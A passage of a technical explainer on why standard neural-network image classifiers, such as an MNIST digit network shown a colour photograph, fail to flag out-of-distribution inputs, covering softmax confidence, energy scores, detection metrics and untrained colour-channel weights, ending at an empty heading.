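# Why Standard Neural-Network Classifiers Do Not Recognise Out-of-Distribution Inputs

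## The grayscale digit classifier and the colour image

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. Most are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples, assuming that later images will come from the same source. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call this the closed-world assumption. It fails, for example, when people upload selfies to a food classifier. A standard classifier cannot decline such an image, so it returns a label from its list, often with a high probability. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, a field since about 2017, try to catch these inputs so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person.

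A simple way to study the failure is to give a colour photograph of a dog to a network trained to read handwritten digits from grayscale images. *Passing a Chicken through an MNIST Model* (Dupont, 2018) describes a similar test with a picture of a chicken, which the network labelled a 5 with a probability of 99.9%.

### The digits and the network

The digits come from MNIST, a dataset that Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had ready by the summer of 1994. It holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing a single digit from 0 to 9 on a grid of 28 by 28 gray pixels. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the production steps, which nobody had fully recorded. The makers began with black-and-white scans, shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and placed it in the 28 by 28 frame with its centre of gravity in the middle. The shrinking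 produces the gray, because a pixel that a stroke only partly covers gets a value between 0 for background and 255 for solid ink.

Some of the writers were Census Bureau employees and some were high school students, whose digits are much harder to read. The makers mixed the two groups so that the training and test images would have similar distributions. Yadav and Bottou trained a version of LeNet-5, a classic small network for this task, and it misread 0.82% of the test digits. Another 50,000 digits from the same source had been missing since the 1990s. On Yadav and Bottou's reconstructions of these, the error was only slightly higher, at 1.08%.

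The network receives 784 numbers, one per pixel. Simple networks arrange them in a single row, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks (LeNet)* explains, while convolutional networks such as LeNet keep the grid and slide small patches of weights across it. In both cases, the first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to them and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The outputs of the last hidden layer are the features. A final layer computes ten weighted sums of the features, one for each digit, and these raw class scores are the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used a plain network of this sort, three layers deep and 256 units wide, which misclassified 1.69% of the test digits.

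Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

p(k|x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k for the image x. Suppose there were only three classes, 7, 1 and 9, and an image produced the logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 64.71, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The largest, 84.4%, is the network's confidence. Raising the first logit from 4 to 6 increases the confidence to 97.6%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many high-confidence errors to the exponential's rapid growth, which means that a small addition to one logit can change the probabilities a lot. Adding 10 to all three logits changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The three probabilities sum to one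 whatever the image shows, so the network can't assign any probability to "none of these".

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a single image, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. If the image in the example is a 7, the loss is −ln 0.844, about 0.17. If it is really a 9, the loss is −ln 0.042, about 3.17, and the next adjustment pushes the logit for 9 up and the other two down. The result is a discriminative classifier, which models p(y|x), the probability of each label given the image. The loss has no term for the input density p(x), which describes how probable the image itself is.

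### A red 7 and a dog

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution that produced the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Another grayscale digit from the same set of forms is in-distribution. A 7 printed in red and the image of the dog are both OOD, but for different reasons.

The red 7 is still a 7, so this is an example of what researchers call covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but their labels still apply. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes this as a change in p(x) between training and testing while p(y|x) stays the same. MNIST contains no red digits from which to estimate p(y|x), so in practice the second condition means that a person would label the red 7 exactly as before. Covariate shift can also be much slighter than a change of colour. Yadav and Bottou found that a rounding error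 had left MNIST digits half a pixel off centre on average, and that training on properly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set.

The dog belongs to none of the ten classes, so it is a case of semantic shift, and any label the network returned would be wrong. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) distinguishes the two shifts by dividing an image's features into semantic and covariate features, with only the semantic ones determining its label. Red ink changes only the covariate features. Which features count as semantic depends on the list of labels. Snow might be background in one dataset, but it is a class in the large photograph collection ImageNet-21K.

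Both shifts can occur in one image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes: a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that never learned the category, and familiar objects at night are a covariate shift. The dog photograph is far from the training data on both axes, because it shows no digit and has colour, texture and background. A gray picture of a shirt on an empty background would also belong to none of the ten digit classes, but it would look much more like an MNIST image. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect* defines semantic shift with p(x) roughly unchanged, which cannot hold for a dog among digits.

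Most research in the field uses "out-of-distribution" to mean semantic shift only, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, on the view that a good classifier should read the red 7 correctly, so a detector need not flag it. They allow exceptions for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where it can be reasonable to reject any input that departs from the training data. The literal meaning of the term covers both semantic shift and changes like the red 7's colour, and it is safer to keep that meaning and say which shift is at issue.

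### How the colour image gets in

A grayscale pixel is stored as one number and a colour pixel as three, for red, green and blue. At 28 by 28 pixels, the dog image therefore contains 2,352 numbers, compared with 784 for a digit. How the program handles this difference depends on a few lines of code unrelated to learning.

(a) The code may convert the photograph to gray before a one-channel network receives it. A common formula adds 0.299 times the red value, 0.587 times the green and 0.114 times the blue, so a pure red pixel of value 255 becomes a gray of 76. The network then receives the red 7 as an ordinary, rather dim gray 7, and the dog as a gray dog. It cannot recover the colour, which was removed before the first layer. Dupont's chicken reached the network this way, as 32 by 32 gray pixels. Hendrycks and Gimpel did the same with CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals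 and vehicles.

(b) The network may have three input channels even though its training images were gray. The number of channels is one dimension of the network's input array, as Grillotti shows for MNIST in *Chapter 6*, a lesson from Imperial College London. To reuse a design meant for colour photographs, someone can copy each gray value into all three channels. Such conversions are routine. In *25th image in train set is Gray-Scale*, on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, doolayer mentions adding one after finding a gray image in a colour dataset. A colour image of a dog fits this network without conversion, since the network accepts all 2,352 numbers, but the three channels now differ from one another for the first time. The first layer's response therefore depends on differences between the channels' weights that had no effect when the images were gray.

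(c) The network may take one channel while the photograph still has three. The array shapes then do not match, and the program stops with an error. SunnyLin, in *Some images in Tiny ImageNet dataset are grayscale instead of RGB*, reported the reverse problem, in which a few one-channel images in a colour collection disrupted training. This is the only route that produces a warning, and the warning concerns only the array's shape. If the same photograph of a dog is saved as a 28 by 28 pixel grayscale file, the program runs without an error.

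### How to measure detection

To test whether a network's computations separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones, researchers compute a detection score for each image and compare it with a threshold. The simplest score is the network's confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. This method accepts an image only if the confidence is above the threshold. A stricter threshold rejects more dog images but also more digits, so a single accuracy figure means little, and researchers mostly use two other measures.

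Suppose ten images get the following confidences:

- Five test digits: 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.90, 0.70
- Five photographs: 0.97, 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.50

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random in-distribution input gets a more in-distribution-like score than a random OOD input. The five digits and five photographs form 25 pairs. The top two digits score higher than all five photographs, the next two score higher than four each, and the digit at 0.70 scores higher than only two. The digit therefore scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 80%. Guessing gives 50%, perfect separation gives 100%, and a value below 50% means the score ranks the two groups the wrong way round.

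FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts at least 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. With only five digits, the threshold has to accept all of them, because four would be only 80%. That puts the threshold at 0.70, where the detector also accepts three of the five photographs, so the FPR@95 is 60%. If the one badly written digit had scored 0.88 instead of 0.70, the FPR@95 would have fallen to 20%, while the AUROC would have risen only from 80% to 88%.

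Both measures remain in use; *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), for example, reports both. Neither accounts for how rare the unfamiliar images are, which matters in practice. If a detector receives 10,000 digits and ten dogs, a threshold that accepts 95% of the digits rejects 500 of them. Even if it rejects every dog, 98% of the rejected images will be digits.

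### The question

Can any quantity that a trained classifier computes for an input x (activations, logits, probabilities) show whether x is in-distribution or OOD reliably enough to be useful? This question is about the classifier alone. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between OOD detection, which computes a score from a trained classifier, and anomaly detection, which tries to model the distribution of normal data.

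Hendrycks and Gimpel treat detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems. An input can pose one problem without the other, as when the network misreads a sloppy 4 from the test set as a 9 or correctly reads a red 7. Confidence alone does not show which problem is present. In their experiments, the digit network's average confidence was 86% on the test digits it misread and 87% on CIFAR-10 photographs converted to grayscale, so confidence in that range could mean a hard-to-read digit or no digit at all.

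Although the classifier gave photographs of frogs and trucks a high average confidence of 87%, it mostly gave MNIST digits even higher confidence. Its confidence scores therefore separated the photographs from the digits with an AUROC of 95%. At least for this pair of datasets, the general claim that a classifier cannot recognise unfamiliar inputs is false.

How well a classifier's confidence detects unfamiliar inputs depends on which inputs count as familiar. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) trained a LeNet-5 on MNIST and used its confidence to separate digits from CIFAR-10 photographs. When only MNIST test digits counted as familiar, the AUROC was 98.7% and the FPR@95 was about 7%. They then added scanned postal digits and photographed house numbers, and required the detector to accept those too. The AUROC fell to 52.2%, close to guessing, and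 the FPR@95 rose to 98%. The added digits outnumbered the MNIST ones by more than three to one, so the second test mostly measures whether the detector can tell photographs of house numbers from other photographs. A score that separates MNIST from everything else may be responding to an image's visual style, in which case it will reject a red 7 as well as a photograph of a dog.

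## What the training objective leaves undetermined

The probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular label is the probability of the image multiplied by the probability of the label given that image. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x)

Cross-entropy depends only on log p(y|x). Computing p(x) as well would not lower the loss, so no gradient pushes the weights towards computing it. The digit network can reduce its loss by learning to separate 7s from 1s, but not by learning to separate 7s from dogs.

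The input density does affect training in one way, because it determines which images turn up. With unlimited training data, the average loss would be

∫ p(x) [ −Σₖ p(k|x) log q(k|x) ] dx

where q stands for the probabilities that the network outputs. Here p(x) is only a weight. A wrong q is expensive where images are common and cheap where they are rare. Where p(x) is zero, the network can output anything without changing the loss. The best possible q is p(k|x) itself, which stays the same if thick-stroked digits become twice as common. Even an ideal classifier's probabilities therefore don't reveal the density.

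MNIST contains no photographs of dogs. If a network trained on MNIST is given one, its output depends on its architecture, its initial weights and whatever it learned from digits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish trucks from cars, which may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog happens to have features that distinguish trucks from cars.

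Unconstrained outputs are not always confident. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on digits mixed with 31,460 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, after removing characters that looked like digits. The network gave 5,301 digits and 343 alphabet characters a confidence of 1, to the limit of the computer's precision. No confidence threshold can reject those 343 characters without also rejecting the 5,301 digits. But only about 1% of the characters reached this confidence, compared with more than half of the digits.

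Extra training data constrains the output only where that data lies. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) built a two-class problem in the plane, with clusters of points around (−10, 0) and (10, 0). They placed outliers close to the clusters and trained the network to assign each class a probability of 50% at those points. The network was still highly confident at many points farther out.

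### The height of the logits

The loss also leaves part of the logits undetermined. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a number added to all of them can vary from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that one can add any function g(x) to all the logits. The loss for an image with correct label y is

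−z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The cross-entropy loss for an image x is the log-sum-exp of its logits minus the logit of the correct class. Adding g(x) to every logit raises both terms by g(x), so the loss stays the same for every image, whatever g is.

The digit network's probabilities therefore depend only on the nine independent differences between its ten logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and *Is Discriminator a Good Feature Extractor?* (2019) proves that no other change to the logits does so.

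The log-sum-exp, log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), is a convenient measure of the overall height of the logits and is never less than the largest logit. For the logits 4, 2 and 1 it is 4.17, and for 14, 12 and 11 it is 14.17. Suppose two networks are identical except that one adds 10 to all its logits when the image is a digit, and the other adds 10 when it is not. They have the same loss, accuracy and confidence on every image. But a detector that treats high logits as a sign of familiarity could accept digits and reject an image of a dog with the first network, and do the opposite with the second.

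### A perfect classifier for two bell curves

A small example shows that the problem remains even when the classifier makes the best possible use of its input. Let each input be a single number x, and let two equally common classes follow normal distributions with variance 1, one with mean −1 and the other with mean +1. The ratio of the two densities at x is exp(−(x−1)²/2) / exp(−(x+1)²/2), which simplifies to exp(2x). The exact probability of the +1 class is therefore

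p(+1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

or sigmoid(2x). The logits x and −x produce exactly this probability, because they differ by 2x. So do the logits log p(x, +1) and log p(x, −1), whose log-sum-exp is log p(x) itself.

| x | Density p(x) | Confidence | Log-sum-exp of x and −x | Log-sum-exp of the joint log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −1.42 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 1.13 | −1.49 |
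| 10 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10.00 | −42.11 |

The data density falls steadily with distance from zero, while the perfect classifier's confidence rises. A detector that treated high confidence as a sign of familiarity would therefore rank these inputs in reverse, with the rarest as the most familiar.

The confidence at x = 10 is justified if the input came from one of the two classes, because a value of 10 is about 485 million times as likely under the +1 class as under the −1 class. But suppose one input in a million comes from a third source, a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 1. At x = 10, this source contributes a density of about 4 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 800 billion times as much as the two known classes together. The input then almost certainly belongs to neither class, but the classifier still labels it +1 with near-certainty.

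The complete reversal depends on how close together the two classes are. If their means move out to −10 and +10, few inputs fall between them, so low confidence does identify unfamiliar inputs there, but not those that lie beyond the classes. At x = 0, the density is about 8 × 10⁻²³ and the confidence is 50%. At x = 20, the density is half as large, but the confidence is indistinguishable from 100%.

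The table's last two columns illustrate the freedom in the logits. The two pairs of logits differ by g(x) = −x²/2 − 2.11, which cancels in the softmax, so they have the same loss. But the log-sum-exp of one pair is the true log density, while that of the other increases as the density falls.

### Reading the classifier as an energy-based model

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, use the free height to represent a density. An energy-based model assigns each input a number E(x), its energy, and converts it into a density by p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z. The constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs, so that the density integrates to one. For a classifier, they define

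p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

Summing over the labels gives p(x) = Σₖ exp(zₖ)/Z, so the energy of x is the negative log-sum-exp of the logits. Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and gives the ordinary softmax. In this sense, they write, every standard discriminative classifier has a generative model hidden inside it.

The algebra is correct, but it works for any logits, good or bad. Applied to the logits x and −x, it would make an input of 10 about 7,000 times as probable as an input of 1. On an unbounded line, Z is infinite for this pair, so they do not define a density, but for images, whose pixel values are limited, Z is finite. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses energy as a surrogate for −log p(x) and drops log Z because it is the same for every input. This does not affect how inputs are ranked, but g(x) varies between inputs and can change their ranking.

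Grathwohl and colleagues obtain a density only by adding log p(x) to the training objective. The gradient of this term lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model's current density. Without the increase, which comes from log Z, training could lower the energy everywhere. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same two adjustments in a version that trains a separate sampler.

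Sampling takes most of the computation. At each training step, the procedure starts from stored samples or random noise and changes the pixels 20 times in the direction of lower energy, adding a little noise each time. Each change takes about as much computation as a training step of an ordinary classifier. Training also diverged regularly, and Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart it. Their final model classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.6% for the same architecture without the density term.

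The trained density did not consistently detect unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary classifier's confidence. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN's street-level images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the density reached an AUROC of 67%, compared with 93% for confidence. When the unfamiliar data were celebrity faces, the density reached 75% and confidence 62%. The comparison did not include the ordinary classifier's own log-sum-exp, so it does not show how much the additional training improved that quantity.

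Another method trains the height without modelling a full density, by adding a loss that lowers the energy of familiar images and raises the energy of a chosen set of outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that, at the optimum of this loss, the class probabilities are the same as a standard classifier's, while the height depends on the probability that an input is familiar rather than an outlier. The height can therefore reflect familiarity without changing the predicted labels, although the outliers used in training determine what counts as unfamiliar.

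### Why the untrained height may still be informative

Liu, Owens and colleagues argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) that ordinary training already aligns energy with the input density. In their example, a standard CIFAR-10 classifier gives nearly the same confidence to a CIFAR-10 photograph (1.0) and an SVHN house number (0.99), but the log-sum-exp of its logits is 11.19 for the photograph and 7.11 for the house number. If these values were log-densities up to a shared constant, the photograph would be about 59 times as probable as the house number.

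Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy lowers the energy of training images. For a single image, a gradient step raises the correct label's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, and lowers each of the others in proportion to its own probability. These changes sum to zero, so the mean logit stays the same, but the log-sum-exp can change because it gives the largest logit the most weight. If the three probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% for 7, 1 and 9, a small step on the logits raises the log-sum-exp when the image is a 7 and lowers it when the image is a 9. In general, the log-sum-exp rises whenever the network already favours the correct label and is not evenly split among the labels. A good classifier labels most training images correctly, so training does tend to lower their energy. But nothing in the loss raises the energy of a dog photograph, and because the photograph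 passes through the same weights, training may lower its energy too.

Training also limits how freely the height can vary in practice. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) examines the weights that connect one feature to all the logits. Adding the same number to each of these weights does not change the loss, so the gradient has no effect on their sum. In the limit of very small training steps, the sum keeps its random initial value. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks the weights, moves the sum towards zero.

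Once these sums are zero, the mean of the ten logits is the same for every image, and the height is no longer free:

log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) = −(1/10) Σₖ log p(k|x) + constant

The log-sum-exp then contains no information beyond the ten probabilities, but it uses them differently from confidence. If the nine losing labels share the remaining probability equally, a confidence of 99% gives a log-sum-exp of 6.1, ignoring the constant, and 99.99% gives 10.3. The score can therefore separate images whose confidences are almost identical, as in Liu and colleagues' example, but it still measures how strongly the network separates the labels. In the bell-curve example, the logits x and −x have a mean of zero for every input, and their log-sum-exp ranks the inputs backwards.

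The untrained height therefore indicates familiarity only if familiar images produce more widely separated logits than unfamiliar ones. This is plausible for a digit network whose features respond strongly to pen strokes and weakly to fur, but the loss does not guarantee it. Srinivas and Fleuret tested an ordinary 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. When they treated its logits as log densities, photographs with added random noise came out as more probable than the clean originals. Adding a training term that aligned the logits with the data reduced this fault but lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. They still suspect that ordinary training aligns the logits somewhat with the density by accident, but they do not explain why it would.

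## What a network trained on gray images does with colour

If a network was trained on gray digits, its output for a coloured image depends partly on how the program prepares the image and partly on first-layer weights that this training could not adjust.

### Conversion to gray

The usual formula for converting colour to gray computes luma, a weighted average of the three colour channels. Bhatta, Mery and colleagues (2023) note in *What's color got to do with it?*, a study of face recognition, that the image-processing library OpenCV uses this formula.

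Suppose a 7 is written in pure red (255, 0, 0) on a medium green background (0, 130, 0). The luma of the ink is 0.299 × 255, or 76.2, and that of the background is 0.587 × 130, or 76.3, so both round to 76. A person with ordinary colour vision can easily read the 7, but the network receives the number 76 repeated 784 times. It would receive the same input if the digit were a 3 or if there were no digit, so no later computation can recover the digit.

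The conversion turns each pixel's three colour values into one, so the colour can change in two independent directions without changing the luma. These changes make up the conversion's null space, the set of changes that a linear map sends to zero. Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) point out in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* that adding a null-space component of any size to an input leaves the output unchanged.

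A detector might still reject the flat gray image, since MNIST contains no blank squares. But it would be responding to the missing digit and would reject a gray card for the same reason. On a black background, a 7 in pure red, a 7 in medium green and a 7 in gray of brightness 76 all reach the network as the same array, so any detection score computed after the conversion is identical for all three.

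### Equal gradients for the three channels

Now suppose that the network has three input channels and that R = G = B in every training pixel. To the weighted sum that a first-layer unit computes, a single pixel contributes

w_R r + w_G g + w_B b

where r, g and b are the pixel's values and the three w's are the unit's weights for them. Let δ be the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's weighted sum. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is δr for the red weight, δg for the green and δb for the blue. When the pixel is gray with brightness v, all three gradients are δv. They remain equal when the program adds them up over a batch of images, or over all the positions where a convolutional layer applies the same weights. The later layers influence δ, but δ is the same for all three weights.

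Gradient descent therefore changes the three weights by the same amount at every step, so the differences between them stay at their initial random values. If the red, green and blue weights start at 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02 and training adds 0.40 to each, they end at 0.43, 0.39 and 0.42. The red weight is still 0.04 larger than the green one.

Common variants of gradient descent don't change this. Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, and this sum is the same for weights whose gradients have been the same. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) specifies that the squaring and division are element-wise, so each weight's update depends on its own gradient history, and three weights with identical histories receive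 identical updates.

If a developer starts from a network pretrained on colour photographs, the differences between the three channel weights come from the colour filters it learned there rather than from random initialisation. Further training on gray digits changes the three weights equally, so those differences remain unless weight decay shrinks them.

Each pixel in a colour image can be split into a gray pixel, whose three values all equal the mean of the original pixel's channels, and a remainder called chroma. The three chroma values sum to zero, so chroma has two independent dimensions per pixel. A 28 by 28 colour image therefore has 784 dimensions of brightness and 1,568 of chroma. Gray digits have no chroma, so training on them with plain gradient descent never changes a first-layer unit's weights along the chroma dimensions.

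Many programs normalise each colour channel by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which changes this result slightly. If all three channels use the same constants, their gradients stay equal. The constants commonly used for ImageNet photographs differ between channels and turn a black pixel into roughly −2.12, −2.04 and −1.80, so the three gradients differ. Each normalised value is still a fixed function of the gray value, so with a fully connected first layer the training images span at most 785 dimensions, one for each pixel's brightness and one for the constant offset between channels. That leaves at least 1,567 untrained directions, which no longer coincide exactly with chroma. Adam also moves the weights somewhat along these directions, because it rescales the unequal gradients separately.

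### What weight decay does to the differences

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) distinguishes two forms of weight decay. L2 regularisation adds a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, so the shrinkage is part of the gradient. Decoupled decay shrinks the weights in a separate step. The two are equivalent in plain gradient descent, but not with momentum or Adam.

In common implementations, decoupled decay multiplies each weight by 1 − (rate × decay) at every step. The updates from the data cancel when one channel's weight is subtracted from another's, so the same factor applies to the difference. Suppose training lasts 60 epochs (passes through the 60,000 digits) with 128 images in a batch. One epoch takes 469 steps, so the total is 28,140. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the remaining share is

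(1 − 0.00005)^28,140 ≈ 0.24

L2 regularisation with momentum removes much more than decoupled decay does. The penalty's gradient is included in momentum's decaying sum of past gradients, so a momentum of 0.9 makes its total effect about ten times as large. Decoupled decay is applied separately from that sum, so momentum does not speed it up.

| Training settings | Share of the initial difference left |
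|---|---|
| No weight decay | 100% |
| Adam with decoupled decay, rate 0.001, decay 0.01 | 75% |
| Decoupled decay, rate 0.1, decay 0.0005 | 24% |
| L2, same rate and decay, momentum 0.9, rate falling steadily to zero | 0.09% |
| L2, same rate and decay, momentum 0.9, constant rate | less than 0.0001% |

These shares were calculated for 28,140 steps, not measured in trained networks. They show that two developers could train networks on the same gray digits and reach similar accuracy, yet the networks could respond very differently to colour.

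Bhatta and colleagues trained face-recognition networks on gray photographs stored in three identical channels, and inspected the 64 first-layer filters of one 50-layer network. In every filter, the weights for red, green and blue were nearly identical. The researchers attribute this to the channels carrying identical information. That explains why the three sets of weights move together, but not why their random starting differences would disappear. Weight decay is a likely explanation, since the networks were trained on millions of images for 20 epochs with a momentum of 0.9, an initial learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, as in the table's last two rows.

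### When the differences vanish

If a unit's three weights are all equal to w, a pixel contributes w(r + g + b), so only the sum of its channels matters. A pure red pixel (255, 0, 0) has the same sum as a gray pixel (85, 85, 85). A pure red 7 on a black background therefore produces the same first-layer outputs as a gray 7 at one-third brightness. The outputs of every later layer are then also the same, so no score based on the network's activations, logits or probabilities can separate the two images.

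This network converts colour to gray itself, weighting the three channels equally. A pure red digit on a pure green background would disappear, because the channel values of each colour sum to 255. The luma formula would keep the digit visible, with the ink at 76 and the background at 150.

The red 7's dimness may still affect the scores. Many networks use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to the weighted sums), multiplying the input by one-third multiplies the logits by one-third. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 would become 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33, and the confidence would fall from 84% to 53%. A confidence threshold might then reject the red 7, but it would also reject a faint gray 7.

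Equal weights can be an advantage when the labels do not depend on colour. Bhatta and colleagues tested their gray-trained networks on five standard sets of mostly colour face photographs. With one of their two loss functions, a 101-layer network averaged 97.48% accuracy, compared with 97.45% for networks trained on colour versions of the same images. An 18-layer network trained on gray was slightly but significantly less accurate than its colour-trained counterpart (96.13% against 96.38%). The deeper network lost no accuracy despite the large change in its inputs, but equal first-layer weights would prevent it from detecting that change.

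A network trained on colour images may not use colour either. Bhatta and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on colour images of faces. About a third of its first-layer filters shrank to nearly zero, and most of the others had similar weights for the three colour channels. When they limited the first layer to one filter, it learned something close to a conversion to gray, and average accuracy barely changed.

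The raw image still shows the colour, so a program can detect it by comparing the image with what the first layer retains. Cook and colleagues propose a score that makes this kind of comparison. It projects a layer's input onto the directions that the layer responds to, then divides the length of the projection by the length of the full input. If only chroma lay in the null space, gray digits would score 1 and pure red digits 0.58. A real first layer with fewer units than inputs also discards many directions of brightness, so its scores would differ from these values. Cook and colleagues also add the score to the training loss. They tested the method on features that another network had extracted from CIFAR-10 photographs, using some classes as unfamiliar data. It outperformed several dedicated outlier detectors but not the best three.

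### When the differences remain

If the three weights differ, a unit's response to a pixel has two parts. One is the pixel's brightness multiplied by the sum of the weights, which training has adjusted. The other depends on the chroma and the differences between the weights. With weights of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.42, a pure red pixel of value 1 contributes 0.43, while a gray pixel of value 1/3 contributes 0.413. The extra 0.017 comes from the random starting values.

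Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse what such untrained weights can do. Their network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, no biases and a single output, whose sign gives one of two classes:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

Each first-layer weight starts as a random number with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. The output weights uᵢ are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and gradient descent trains only the first layer. All training inputs lie in a linear subspace, a flat set through the origin, and ℓ is the number of dimensions missing from it. This assumption is an idealisation for natural photographs, but gray images copied into three channels satisfy it exactly. For these images, d is 2,352 and ℓ is at least 1,568.

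Their Theorem 4.1 concerns the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how quickly the output changes as the image changes. With probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), the part of this gradient that lies in the missing dimensions has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

where k is the number of hidden units active for the image. The proof rests on the fact that the weights in these dimensions are still independent random numbers after training. Consider a two-class version of the digit network, which separates 7s from 1s. If half its units are active, the bound is the square root of 1/6, or about 0.41. The probability of an exception is about 10⁻⁴³.

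A gradient of 0.41 means that a change of length 0.01 in the most sensitive chroma direction changes the output by about 0.0041. The colour of ordinary ink is unlikely to lie in that direction. Suppose a 7 has 100 pure red pixels on a 0-to-1 scale, so that its chroma has length 8.2. In a network of this kind, the random weights would typically shift the output by only about 0.12 relative to a gray 7 of the same brightness. A colour pattern of equal length aligned with the gradient would shift it by about 4.7, if the output changed linearly over that distance. The large gradient therefore matters mainly for colours chosen to exploit it, and red ink may leave the label unchanged.

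Theorem 5.1 constructs one direction, outside the subspace of the training data, that can flip the label of any input in that subspace. The direction is a sum of the hidden units' untrained weights, with signs chosen according to the output weights. If the correct class is positive, moving along this direction increases the inputs to the hidden units that lower the output, without increasing the inputs to those that raise it. Only the distance needed to flip the label depends on the individual image.

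The theorem requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits the width of the network. With 1,568 missing dimensions, the right-hand side is about 1,406 for five hidden units and 1,815 for six, so the condition holds only for networks with at most five hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of their proof, so wider networks may also be vulnerable, but the theorem doesn't prove this for a digit network with hundreds of units.

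Limits on pixel values weaken the result further for images. For a five-unit network with two active units that oppose the predicted class, the theorem guarantees a flip within a distance of about 35 times the output. The chroma of a 28 by 28 image has a length of at most about 23, even if every pixel is fully saturated. A black or white pixel cannot gain chroma without changing brightness. Most of an MNIST image is black, so only the gray pixels at the edges of the strokes can change in chroma alone.

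Smaller initial weights reduce the sensitivity. Melamed and colleagues show that if the initial weights have standard deviation β, the gradient in the missing dimensions is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. In the digit example, this upper bound is 0.82 for the standard initialisation. Reducing β to 1/(d√2) keeps the gradient to at most 1/√d, about 0.02. L2 regularisation multiplies the bound by the fraction of the initial weights that remains, so if 24% remains, the bound falls from 0.82 to about 0.20.

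Melamed and colleagues also tested a three-layer network on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions, searching for the smallest change that altered the label. When they divided the first layer's initial weights by a constant, a larger change was needed outside the data's subspace, but the change needed within it stayed almost the same. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) describes a related effect of initialisation in networks trained on a simple logical task. Networks in the "rich" regime, which small initial weights favour, ignored irrelevant inputs, while "lazy" networks projected every input at random into the hidden layer.

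### Deeper networks

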